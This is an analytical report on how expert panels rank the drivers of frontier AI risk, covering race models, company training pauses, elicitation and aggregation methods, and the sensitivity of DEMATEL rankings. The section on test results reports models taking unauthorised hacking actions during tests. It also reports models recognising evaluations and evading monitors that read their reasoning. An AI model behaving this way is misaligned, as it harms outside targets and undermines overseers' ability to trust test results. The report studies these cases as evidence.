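Economic theory offers a reason managers might race even if they fully understood the danger. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs that each choose how much of their compute to devote to capability research. In the model, arriving earlier improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any one lab wipes out what all three have at stake. Each lab therefore bears only part of the danger its speed creates.

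The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the three labs race, the period lasts 18 months and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. If a common rule set the research share that was best for the labs jointly, the period would last 69 months and the probability would be 4.1%.

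Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then adjusted the labs' sensitivity to the prize until they chose to race at that speed. The figures are therefore not estimates of what racing does in the real world. At that speed, another month of delay would reduce the cumulative hazard, a running total of the danger, by 0.083. Labs that were merely impatient and ignored the danger to the other two would accept the delay for any reduction above 0.0075. Since the model assumes that they race anyway, the attraction of the prize has to explain the difference. Gan's result is that if labs race this fast in the face of this much danger, the prize must be a large part of the reason.

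The 69-month figure also depends on assumptions. In the model, compute doubles every six months, and quadrupling the compute for research only doubles the pace of progress. Under Gan's formula for arrival dates, labs with a 69-month takeoff spend about 0.06% of their compute on capability research, compared with 50% in the race. The common rule therefore comes close to halting this research, and the labs still finish because their total compute grows almost 3,000-fold over the 69 months.

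Even within the model, the importance of the contest for the prize depends on the assumed danger at full speed. Gan calculates the effects of removing the contest first and of removing the labs' disregard for one another's losses first. On average across the two orders, the contest explains 65% of the difference in catastrophe probability between racing and the common rule if the danger at full speed is 75%, and 44% if it is 25%.

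The model also holds safety effort fixed, so it supports a link from race pressure to the speed of development but provides no evidence that racing weakens evaluation. In a separate calculation, Gan had every lab use 25% of its compute for safety, five times the usual amount. This lowered the probability of catastrophe in the race from 75% to 53.6%, a much smaller drop than under the common rule.

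#### Real companies

Evidence from real companies is mixed. In the case of the Uber crash, fear of looking worse than competitors contributed to a decision to switch off a safety feature. When METR assessed Anthropic, the company let it see a great deal of internal information but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, so competition limited what outsiders could check but did not prevent the evaluation.

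Events in the summer of 2026 are evidence on the other side. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some training after their models took unauthorised actions against real targets during tests. Anthropic had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work, starting in April. Nolan describes the two companies as competing to look more attuned to safety while trying not to slow down so much that customers would leave. Competition can apparently increase safety effort when customers or governments are paying attention.

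More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies also signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a way of slowing development if necessary. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by carrying on whatever the other does, although both would prefer that both stopped. The letter is consistent with that comparison, since employees who thought their own company could safely slow down alone would have less reason to ask for the government's help. The letter is evidence of what employees believe about the race, but it doesn't show how much the race has reduced testing.

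A more useful study would compare how long companies tested their models before different launches. If race pressure weakens evaluation, testing should be shorter when a rival has just released a better model. Until someone does this study, a panel has little basis for rating the strength of the link as 2, as in the invented example, rather than 1 or 3.

### Test results and release decisions

Weak evaluation increases deployment only if better tests would have delayed or narrowed a release. Training pauses in 2026 show that companies sometimes change their plans after a test goes badly. OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks after several of its models breached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during an internal test. Anthropic stopped for several weeks after two incidents, including one in which its Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test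 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

These cases give only limited support for the link. Both companies interrupted training, which delays a future model but doesn't stop the release of a finished one. They were also responding to incidents that affected outsiders, and a worrying score on a routine test might not have led them to do the same.

Anthropic's announcements of November 2026 are more relevant. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slowdown in September. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports on his follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, in which he announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. This is a clear example of a developer delaying deployment because its safeguards were inadequate. But because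 the missing safeguard was a filter, the case is better evidence of how Anthropic responds to a known weakness than of the value of finding one.

The same essay announced a delay in training. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and that no incident prompted the decision. Amodei calls six weeks a very substantial delay in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

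Others think Anthropic's six-week delay to one training run will achieve little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomes the essay as a step in the right direction but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay, so capabilities may be postponed by much less than six weeks. A panel member who scored this link by the length of the announced pause would greatly overstate the pause's effect.

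All of these are also cases that companies chose to publicise. A company has little reason to announce that it launched a model despite a worrying result, so a list of pauses can't show how often test results change a decision.

#### Models that recognise tests

A test result is a good guide to deployment only if the model behaves the same way in use as it did in the test. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which reports its safety tests, gives reason to doubt that it does. According to the extracts in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), the model showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing that OpenAI was evaluating it. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

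The UK AI Security Institute had the same difficulty when it replayed the Mythos 5 incident with other models (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, 2026). Newer Claude models attacked the target less often but said more often that they were in a test. The lower attack rate alone can't show whether they are safer or only behaved better because they recognised the test.

Mistaking reality for a test could also be dangerous. Anthropic's explanation of the original incident was that Mythos 5 still believed it was in a simulation after seeing evidence that it was connected to the live internet. That explanation looks incomplete, because in the institute's replays, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the attack rate.

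Models' ability to recognize tests can weaken evaluation even at a company that is spending more on tests and is under no pressure from rivals. Other causes have the same effect. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Tillman (2026) argues in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* that some models now keep improving when users give them far more compute for a task than they ever had in training. If so, an evaluator with a modest budget would underestimate what the model could do for a user who spends more.

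Tillman presents this as a current belief, but if it is right, the map needs an arrow from compute to weak evaluation. The fictional matrix at the start included that arrow, but the later invented example left it out. Omitting it could make race pressure look more influential than it is. More capable models may both intensify the race and be harder to test, and a panel that sees racing increase as testing gets weaker could mistake this for an effect of racing on testing.

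### Feedback from deployment

Deployment leads to more compute partly because revenue from customers helps pay for that compute. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd describes a cycle in which better models bring in more revenue, which buys more compute for the next ones. Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026.

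The rising growth rate doesn't show that the loop is getting stronger. By Todd's figures, OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. As Anthropic becomes a larger part of the total, the combined rate moves towards tenfold even if neither company speeds up.

Growth has since become less even. In December 2026, Fortune put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier (*OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating*). The Next Web reported an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion for the third quarter (*OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, 2026). On those figures, revenue covered less than half of the company's costs, and investors had to cover the rest.

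Investors may provide the money because a launch went well, which would be an effect of deployment on compute. They may also provide it because they expect a race and want their company to win, in which case the arrow to compute should start at race pressure. Revenue figures can't show which reason applies, but interviews with investors might, or a comparison of how much companies raised before and after successful launches.

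The evidence for the link from deployment to race pressure is less direct. Nolan's account of companies worried about losing customers to a more capable rival is consistent with this link, and so is the tendency of players in the race experiment to choose Unsafe after their opponent had. However, the players were reacting to a rival's risky development, not to a product launch. A company might respond to a launch by hurrying its own release, cutting prices or doing nothing.

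Deployment can also help competitors catch up. The Business Times' sources say that safeguards against distillation have slowed Chinese developers, which suggests that the released models had been helping them. A smaller gap gives the leader more reason to hurry, but it may ease the race pressure on the company behind. If people take risks because they are falling behind, as Fernández Domingos and Han suspect, distillation could make the follower more careful and the leader less so.

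In the extreme case of sharing in Gan's model, every lab publishes its capability findings at once, so no lab can get ahead of the others and all of them slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan acknowledges that real releases fall well short because they come late, leave out private research and also reach foreign rivals. Still, the case shows that "deployment" needs a careful definition before a panel scores it, because selling access to a model and publishing how it works could have opposite effects on race pressure, which a single score would average.

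### Confidence in each link

The confidence levels are judgements about the direction of each link. Even a link with high confidence could be weak.

| Link | Likely direction | Type of evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute to capability | More compute, more capability | Company accounts, training experiments and formulas with assumed strengths | High |
| Compute to deployment | More compute, earlier releases | Forecasts from unnamed sources at Chinese companies | Medium |
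| Compute to weak evaluation | More compute, harder testing | One researcher's argument about compute per task | Low |
| Race pressure to speed of development and deployment | More pressure, faster | Economic theory, an exploratory game result and statements by companies | Medium |
| Race pressure to weak evaluation | More pressure, weaker tests, though public attention may reverse this | Role-playing games, the Uber case and METR's redacted assessment | Low to medium |
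| Weak evaluation to deployment | Weaker tests, earlier releases | Pauses that companies announced, mostly of training | Medium |
| Deployment to race pressure | More deployment, more pressure, but sharing research could reduce it | Press reports, with a loose parallel in the race experiment | Low to medium |
| Deployment to compute | More deployment, more compute | Revenue figures, which leave out investors' motives | Medium |

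## How much does the ranking depend on who is asked and how?

The organisers of an expert study can change which driver ranks first by how they divide up the drivers, word the questions, choose the panel and combine its answers. Nobody has measured how much these choices matter on a map of frontier AI. In the generative AI study by Jonnala and colleagues, toxic output ranged from first to seventh place depending on which group was asked. The other evidence comes from invented maps, experiments on simpler subjects, and forecasts about AI that didn't involve scoring links between drivers.

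### Choosing the drivers

In the invented example with harm as a fifth variable, deployment had the most direct influence and race pressure the most total influence. Suppose the organisers replace race pressure with two drivers, corporate racing and national racing. Corporate racing takes over the links to weak evaluation and deployment, and national racing takes over the link to compute. Compute and deployment now act on corporate racing as strongly as they acted on race pressure. The only new link, with a strength of 2, runs from national to corporate racing, because governments in a race push their companies to hurry. The scaling divisor is still 6.

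| Influence given | Direct, before | Total, before | Direct, after | Total, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment | 6 | 1.83 | 6 | 1.67 |
| Race pressure | 5 | 2.01 | – | – |
| Corporate racing | – | – | 4 | 1.54 |
| Compute | 3 | 1.45 | 3 | 1.31 |
| National racing | – | – | 3 | 1.23 |
| Weak evaluation | 4 | 0.97 | 4 | 0.95 |

Deployment now leads both rankings, so the study would no longer report a change at the top. The panel's views on racing have not changed, but racing's influence is now split between two rows. The ranking by total effect on harm changes less. Corporate racing is third, as race pressure was, behind deployment and weak evaluation, and national racing is last.

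Leaving out a middle step also changes the scores, because it turns indirect influence into direct influence. In the original example, race pressure has no direct link to harm. If the organisers dropped weak evaluation from the list, and DEMATEL's divisor stayed at 6, the panel would need to add a direct link of strength 2 × 3 / 6 = 1 to replace the missing path. Race pressure's direct effect on harm would then rise from 0 to 1, and its indirect effect would fall by 1. No real panel would adjust every link perfectly for the missing driver, but if one did, race pressure's total effect on harm would stay the same.

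Organisers often start with a long list of drivers and shorten it. Broll and Blumberg, in *Constructing Consistent Energy Scenarios using Cross Impact Matrices*, reduced many possible influences on the energy system to a few key drivers, which limited the experts' workload. The test for dropping a driver matters a great deal in a study of indirect influence. In the original example, cutting the driver with the weakest direct links would remove compute, which ranks third in DEMATEL's total and second in MICMAC's settled order. It is safer to fix the list before scoring starts and then recalculate the ranking with one or two alternative lists.

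### Wording the questions

Experts may include indirect effects even when the organisers ask for direct ones. People make a similar mistake in experiments where they learn how a small system works. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026) reviews studies in which X affected Z only through Y, but participants frequently believed that X also affected Z directly. They seem to have judged one link at a time and treated everything that changed after X as a direct effect of X.

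On a causal map, this mistake causes the double counting that Arcade and colleagues warn against. Suppose the panel keeps weak evaluation on the list but also scores race pressure's direct effect on harm at 2, because they are thinking of skipped tests and hurried launches. Race pressure's direct score rises from 5 to 7, passing deployment's 6. The calculation then adds the paths through weak evaluation and deployment. In the ranking by total effect on harm, race pressure moves from third to second, almost level with deployment (0.68 against 0.70, with the divisor now 7).

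Stankov, Useche and colleagues (2021), in *Using cause-effect graphs to elicit expert knowledge for cross-impact balance analysis*, designed their questionnaire to reduce double counting. They were studying food, transport and health in Latin American cities with cross-impact balance analysis, a method related to the influence matrix. In this method, experts score how far each state of one factor (such as high car use) favours or hinders each state of another. The interviewer first asked whether one factor directly influenced the other. Experts who knew causal diagrams were also asked whether they could draw a direct arrow between the two. If the answer was no, the interviewer entered zeros and moved on. If it was yes, the expert picked a graph of the relationship and explained the choice, and the interviewer repeated the meaning back so that the expert could correct it. Stankov and colleagues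 piloted the questionnaire on six people but don't report testing whether it reduced double counting.

A question about AI with the same purpose could read: "If race pressure rose sharply next month and every other driver on this list stayed as it is, how much worse would tests for dangerous capabilities be a year later?" Holding the other drivers fixed excludes influence that passes through them. Defining weak evaluation as worse tests for dangerous capabilities keeps one expert from scoring the tests' accuracy while another scores how many tests a company publishes. The time limit matters because a launch can alarm a rival within weeks, while a new data centre takes years to build. Without a limit, two experts who agree about compute could score it differently because one is thinking about next year and the other about the next decade.

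The organisers can use a written reason for each link to catch the mistakes that remain. If an expert writes that racing causes harm because companies skip tests, the expert has described a path through weak evaluation, and the organisers can ask whether racing has any direct effect beyond that. People often leave such steps out unless someone asks. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to analyse what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI, and counted about a third of the speakers' causal claims as unstated.

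Written reasons are better for checking the scores than for replacing them. Ambuehl and colleagues describe a study in which people wrote down what they thought had caused a rise in inflation, and two assistants turned each answer into a causal diagram. When one assistant included a link, the other included it too 77% of the time, but their diagrams were identical for only 51% of the answers.

The type of question can also change how much experts appear to disagree. In *Effects of question formats on causal judgments and model evaluation*, Shou and Smithson compared questions about whether a causal link exists, how strong it is and what will happen next. The format substantially affected both the average answer and how similar the answers were. An analyst might use the spread of scores to decide which drivers are too close to separate, but another type of question might have produced a different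 spread.

### Filling the matrix

Each expert must give n(n − 1) scores for a list of *n* drivers. For 20 drivers that is 380 scores, which would take more than three hours at 30 seconds each, not counting time to write down reasons. Adding one more driver means another 40 scores.

Fatigue could affect the ranking. A tired expert who puts a 1 in every remaining cell makes the map denser and the drivers more alike, and both changes bring the direct and total rankings closer together. If all the experts work through the rows in the same order, they give the last few drivers the least thought. Giving each expert a different order would spread this effect across the drivers but wouldn't remove it.

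Experts could instead draw their own maps, adding only the arrows they think are there. Hodgkinson, Maule and Bown compared this method with asking about each pair of factors in *Causal Cognitive Mapping in the Organizational Strategy Field*. The pairwise questions produced more elaborate maps, but participants found the task harder and less engaging, and thought the maps represented their views less well.

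People can feel well represented by inaccurate answers, and accuracy is difficult to test unless the researchers know the right answer. Tatlidil, Sloman and colleagues (2025), in *A comparison of methods to elicit causal structure*, solved this problem by using everyday objects such as lamps and bicycles. Some participants drew arrows between the parts of each object. Others answered a question about each pair of parts, such as whether a desk lamp's bulb would still give light if someone removed the outlet. The researchers compared both sets of responses with their own map of how each object works.

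| | Drawing | Questions about each pair |
|---|---|---|
| **Four lights and lamps** | | |
| Average number of links | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| Real links found | 54% | 75% |
| Absent links wrongly included | 12% | 18% |
| **Ten other objects** | | |
| Average number of links | 8.4 | 21.8 |
| Real links found | 29% | 54% |
| Absent links wrongly included | 9% | 23% |

Participants who answered questions about each pair found more of the real links but also reported more links that weren't real. They were more accurate in each experiment on a measure that combines both, although in the second the difference was statistically significant for only three of the ten objects. Tatlidil and colleagues suspect that the questions made people consider links they would otherwise have overlooked.

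These results only partly apply to AI. The participants were members of the public, and nobody has a correct map of AI racing to check experts' answers against. The pairwise questions also asked about any effect, direct or indirect, and the researchers later deleted a direct link if a chain of other links could explain it. This deletion works for a lamp, where no part affects another both directly and through a third. On an AI map it would delete real links, because race pressure plausibly speeds up deployment directly as well as by weakening evaluation.

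Still, the number of links affects how direct and total rankings compare. In the second experiment, pairwise questions produced more than twice as many links as drawing did for the same kinds of object. Since the two rankings tend to agree on dense maps, the same panel may find that indirect influence changes the ranking little when it fills in a full matrix but a lot when it draws freely.

A missing link on a drawn map is also ambiguous. *Causal Discovery Should Embrace the Wisdom of the Crowd* (2026) points out that experts usually find it easier to name the links they know than to rule out all the others, but that the analyst then can't easily tell whether the experts rejected a missing link or never considered it. A completed matrix can be ambiguous too. In the Cascade Institute's *Polycrisis Core Model v2.5 technical synopsis of results* (2025), which describes a model of interacting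 global crises, a zero can mean that there is little or no influence, that opposing influences roughly cancel out, or that the team was too uncertain to judge. A separate "don't know" option would distinguish uncertainty from the other two meanings.

Another solution is to divide the matrix among the panel. If 380 links each need five scores and the panel has 20 members, each member scores 95 links. The organisers could give people the links they know best, but they should be careful about giving one person a whole row. An expert who scores every effect *of* compute, and scores generously, pushes compute up the ranking. If the same expert scores every effect *on* compute, the extra points are spread across all the drivers that affect it, which distorts the ranking less. If everyone scored a few of the same links, the organisers could see who tends to give high scores.

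*Cross-Impact Analysis with Crowdsourcing for Constructing Consistent Scenarios* proposes crowdsourcing to help address common complaints about these methods, including that they take a long time and rely on a small pool of experts. A crowd would spread the work, but few people outside an AI company know how it responds when a test result arrives a week before a launch.

### Feedback and lasting disagreement

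Among possible panelists, employees of frontier AI companies know most about how test results affect releases, but they have an interest in the answer. Outside researchers have less at stake but see less of the process. If experts score only the links they are familiar with, as Saeri and colleagues let them do with risks, different drivers' scores may come from different people.

Most panels then go through at least one round of feedback. Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method for this. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) chose a modified version of Delphi, the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate). Experts research the question and answer it privately, discuss the differences between their answers, and answer privately again. The organisers then combine the second set of answers mathematically, so the experts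 don't have to agree. Murray and colleagues also ask for a most likely value and a range instead of a single number.

They developed this method mainly for AI-assisted cyberattacks, which they break down into a sequence of steps. They don't claim it suits more diffuse risks that build up through cascading effects, and some effects of race pressure build up this way. The two rounds of private answers would still be useful for scoring links, because discussion can reveal that two experts were using different definitions. The organisers should probably keep the resulting ranking hidden until the scores are final. Otherwise, an expert who dislikes a driver's position could change a few scores to move it.

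Discussion doesn't always lead people to agree. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an eight-week adversarial collaboration on AI risk, in which 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 who were sceptical worked together to find out why they disagreed. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical concerned participant spent 31.

The groups forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The final medians still differed by a factor of more than 160. Both groups could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason they disagreed. They also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might change people's minds.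 The answer to one of the best questions they found would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap.

The groups were much closer on a broader question, which covered the next thousand years and a wider set of severe outcomes, including a large fall in population or wellbeing. The sceptics' median estimate was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. Much of the original disagreement was therefore about how soon and how completely things would go wrong. A causal map that ends in a vague harm and has no time limit could hide that disagreement.

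The concerned participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics tended to doubt that such arguments are useful for forecasting. This difference affects indirect influence, because two experts could give every link the same score and still disagree about how much a four-step path should count. Another round of scoring wouldn't resolve that disagreement, because it is about the method.

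The organisers picked these participants because they disagreed, so a typical panel may be less divided. The concerned group also came through referrals from staff at the project's funder and from the effective altruism community, and nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters (people with an unusually good forecasting record). But Koçak and colleagues reached a compatible result with a different method. Among the podcast guests, disagreement about existential risk came mainly from forecasts and causal claims, and less from values. If the same is true of AI experts generally, a panel scoring links would be scoring the things its members disagree about.

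### Combining the answers

Analysts usually average the experts' scores for each link and then calculate one ranking. *Barriers and Implications of 5G Technology Adoption for Hospitals in Western China* follows this standard DEMATEL procedure. *Key mechanisms for chlamydia control in Guangdong, China*, which used MICMAC, took medians after a discussion and required at least two-thirds of the raters to agree. With three raters, a link scored 3, 3 and 0 would pass that test with a median of 3, which doesn't reflect the dissenting 0.

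Some evidence supports building a group's map from individual ones. Vo, Poole and Courtney (2005) compared three approaches in *An Empirical Comparison of Collective Causal Mapping Approaches* and found that aggregate mapping, which merges members' separate maps, performed best at the group level. But merging maps is risky when the panel contains two opposed camps.

An average of 1.5 can mean that half the panel chose 1 and half chose 2, or that half chose 0 and half chose 3. In the second case, nobody thinks the effect is moderate. The problem gets worse when the analyst multiplies links. Suppose half the panel thinks that racing badly weakens testing (3) but that test results never affect a release (0). The other half thinks that racing has no effect on testing (0) but that test results matter a lot (3). Every expert believes that the path from racing through testing to deployment has a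 strength of zero. The averaged map gives it a strength of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, an indirect influence that nobody on the panel believes in.

The reverse can also happen. If half the panel gives both links a 3 and the other half gives both a 0, the average strength of the path is (9 + 0) / 2 = 4.5, but the averaged map still shows 2.25. In general, if *x* and *y* are an expert's scores for the two links,

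average of xy = (average of x)(average of y) + covariance of x and y

where the covariance is positive if experts who give one link a high score tend to give the other a high score too. Averaging the links first leaves the covariance out. Direct influence doesn't have this problem, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. The way an analyst combines experts can therefore change the total ranking while leaving the direct one alone.

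The alternative is to calculate a ranking for each expert and average the positions. This keeps each expert's paths intact, but it can put a driver first that is not first in any expert's ranking. For example, half the panel might have the order race pressure, compute, weak evaluation, deployment, and the other half deployment, compute, weak evaluation, race pressure. Compute would then have the best average position, despite being second in both orders. Averaging positions also ignores how far apart the scores were. When a panel is split into two camps, two separate rankings would be more informative than any average.

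#### Mixing fuzzy cognitive maps

Analysts can merge fuzzy cognitive maps even if the experts listed different drivers. Adigun, Panda and Kosko (2026) do this in two stages in *Combining Relevant Expert Knowledge Using Mixtures of Feedback Fuzzy Cognitive Maps*. First they add any missing drivers to each expert's map, with all of those drivers' links set to zero, and combine the maps into a mixture by taking a weighted average. Then they compare each map's predictions with the mixture's, after adjusting each map for what the others contain. Experts whose maps' predictions differ more from the mixture's get more weight in a second mixture.

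The zeros assigned to omitted drivers in the first stage are questionable. If three of seven experts include a driver and each gives one of its links a weight of 0.7, an equal mixture gives that link 0.3, as if the other four had considered and rejected it. Opposite signs can also cancel out. If half the panel thinks competition weakens testing and the other half thinks it strengthens testing because customers are watching, the average may be close to zero, and the link disappears from the map even though it is the one people feel most strongly about.

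Adigun and colleagues tested the second stage on seven synthetic experts, which they made by randomly changing a map of 13 factors in stroke. In one case, they switched on the factor "age". The first mixture settled into a state with no risk of stroke, while the reweighted mixture kept returning to a state with a risk, which is more plausible medically. However, one synthetic expert had half of the weight in the first mixture and only 8–13% in the reweighted mixtures they list, so part of the improvement may come from reducing that expert's dominance.

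The test can't show that unusual experts deserve extra weight. The synthetic experts' maps differed only through random changes to one original, so an expert who stood out may just have had more errors. Adigun and colleagues allow for a separate credibility weight that could correct for this, but they gave all seven experts the same weight. On a real panel on AI risk, the expert with the most unusual map might have noticed something the others missed or read the grid the wrong way round.

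### Language models as a panel

A language model can answer 380 questions without fatigue and at very little cost. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (Ross and Ross, 2026) used a single model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, to simulate five experts on Germany's energy transition, covering policy, technology, infrastructure, society and the international context. The simulated experts chose 15 factors with three possible states each, then scored how each state of a factor affects each state of every other factor. This produced 1,890 scores, each with a confidence rating from 1 to 5.

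The simulated experts were told to criticise one another and not to agree too quickly, but they had to reach a single answer on every item. Ross and Ross kept more than 250,000 words of transcripts, so a reader can look up the reasoning behind each score, which is rarely possible with a human panel. They also ran the analysis 10,000 times with random changes to the scores, basing the size of some changes on the model's own confidence ratings. This tests whether small errors would alter the results, but it wouldn't reveal a large mistake in a score that the model had given a high confidence rating.

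Ross and Ross present the study as a proof of concept and don't compare the matrix with one from human experts. Five characters played by one model share the same training, so their agreement should count as closer to one opinion than to five. Ross and Ross mention that different models could play the experts, but that may not help much.

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment. The average answer was 10.2%. The standard deviation was 4.6 percentage points, compared with 23.0 among 1,321 AI researchers who had answered the same question in an earlier survey. Answers varied less among newer models than among older ones.

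Kauk warns that the models' answers are unlikely to be independent judgements. Their training data probably included published surveys on this question, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. The models also mostly agreed on the most likely cause, which was loss of control over AI in 88% of answers and competitive pressure in 10%. A panel of such models might therefore produce a very stable ranking of drivers that mostly repeats whatever view was common in their training data.

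A standard formula shows how little a large panel adds when its members make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two members have a correlation of ρ, then *n* members are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.8, a figure chosen only for illustration, 241 models would be worth 1.25 independent experts. Human experts also read the same papers and talk to one another, so their errors are correlated too, but the wide spread of their answers suggests that they share fewer assumptions.

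Murray and colleagues also use language models as estimators, but only after checking the models' answers against those of human experts. To do the same check for a map of AI drivers, a human panel could score 40 of the 380 links, chosen at random, and the organisers could compare those scores with the models'. A close match would justify using the models to predict the panel's scores for the other 340, including any mistakes the panel would have made.

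## How much does the ranking depend on weights and calculation choices?

An analyst can change which driver comes first without changing any of the panel's answers. In the invented five-variable example, race pressure led deployment by 2.01 to 1.83 in DEMATEL's total ranking. Any one of three small changes puts deployment back in first place:

| Version | Deployment | Race pressure | Compute | Weak evaluation |
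|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, divisor 6 | 1.83 | 2.01 | 1.45 | 0.97 |
| Divisor 12 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Links scored 0, 1, 4, 9 instead of 0, 1, 2, 3, divisor 14 | 1.44 | 1.35 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Link from race pressure to deployment lowered from 2 to 1, divisor 6 | 1.65 | 1.47 | 1.29 | 0.94 |

Doubling the divisor gives longer paths less weight. The scale of 0, 1, 4 and 9 keeps the links in the same order of strength but treats a strong link as nine times as strong as a weak one, instead of three times. Only the last version changes an answer, by one point on one link. Compute stays above weak evaluation in all three versions, though narrowly in two.

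These reversals show why a lead of 10% needs checking before anyone relies on it, but not how often reversals happen in real maps, because the example was already close to a tie at the top.

### Turning words into numbers

Experts usually answer in words such as "weak", "medium" and "strong", which only put the effects in order. Arcade and colleagues describe their grades from 1 to 3 as qualitative, but MICMAC multiplies them. Multiplication makes sense only if a medium effect is twice as large as a weak one and a strong effect three times as large. With these grades, a path with a weak link and a strong link scores 1 × 3 = 3, and a path with two medium links scores 2 × 2 = 4. If the analyst had coded "strong" as 5, the first path would score 5 and rank above the second.

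Adding scores has a milder version of the same problem, because a row sum treats three weak links as equal to one strong link. The direct ranking therefore also depends on the coding. Race pressure has a higher direct score than weak evaluation on the original scale, but on the scale of 0, 1, 4 and 9, weak evaluation scores 10 and race pressure scores 9.

In the invented example, both links with a score of 3 lead to harm, where every path stops. Stretching the top of the scale therefore favors deployment, which has one of those links, and compressing it favors race pressure, which has neither. *Introducing the λ-Scale DEMATEL method* (Ebrahimi, 2023) proposes a scale that can do either. It sets low influence at 0.222, medium at 0.327, high at 0.466 and very high at 0.889, so high is only about twice low, while very high is four times low. With the low, medium and high values, race pressure's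 lead in the example grows to 2.21 against 1.95. Ebrahimi derives the spacing from a mathematical constant, which is no evidence that experts who choose "high" mean an effect about twice as large as "low".

A panel could avoid much of this problem by estimating quantities. An expert might estimate how many weeks of testing a company would cut if a rival released a better model, and how much earlier the company would launch for each week cut. Multiplying those answers gives an effect in weeks. The links in NASA's medical map were probabilities, which can also be multiplied meaningfully. But many experts would struggle to give such numbers for something as broad as race pressure, and any precise figures they gave could still be guesses.

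### How quickly influence fades

With a scaling divisor of 6, a strong link (scored 3) passes on half of an effect, and two such links in a row pass on a quarter. With a divisor of 12, those shares fall to a quarter and a sixteenth. The choice of divisor therefore makes a claim about how influence fades in the real world, but analysts generally pick one to make the sum converge.

Network researchers do the same. *Scalable Katz Ranking Computation in Large Static and Dynamic Graphs* (2018) uses a common default that amounts to dividing by one more than the largest number of links any member has. It gives three reasons, none of which concerns how quickly influence fades: the sum is certain to converge, the number is easy to compute, and other researchers use it.

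DEMATEL's users don't even agree on one rule. Chen and Huang (2022), in *A Novel DEMATEL Approach by Considering Normalization and Invertibility*, give the conventional divisor as the largest row sum or the largest column sum, whichever is larger. Dong uses the largest row sum, and Ahmad and colleagues use whichever of the two is smaller. All three rules give 6 in the original example, but they can disagree once the scale changes:

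- On the scale of 0, 1, 4 and 9, the largest row sum is 14 and the largest column sum is 18. With 14, compute is ahead of weak evaluation by 0.87 to 0.82. With 18, it is behind by 0.55 to 0.61. Deployment ranks first either way.
- If "strong" counts as 4 and the other scores stay the same, the two sums are 7 and 8. With 7, race pressure leads by less than 0.01. With 8, deployment leads by 1.29 to 1.25.

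Under the conventional rule, unrelated drivers can also affect the order. Suppose the panel adds two more causes of harm, such as stolen models and careless users, and each affects only harm, with a strength of 3. Harm's column sum rises from 6 to 12, and the divisor rises with it. Deployment then overtakes race pressure, 0.64 to 0.62, although the new drivers have no link to either and the original scores have not changed.

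Over the whole range of possible divisors, the invented example produces four different orders:

| Divisor | Order by total influence |
|---|---|
| 2.93 to 3.6 | Race pressure, compute, deployment, weak evaluation |
| 3.6 to 10.2 | Race pressure, deployment, compute, weak evaluation |
| 10.2 to 14.3 | Deployment, race pressure, compute, weak evaluation |
| Above 14.3 | Deployment, race pressure, weak evaluation, compute |

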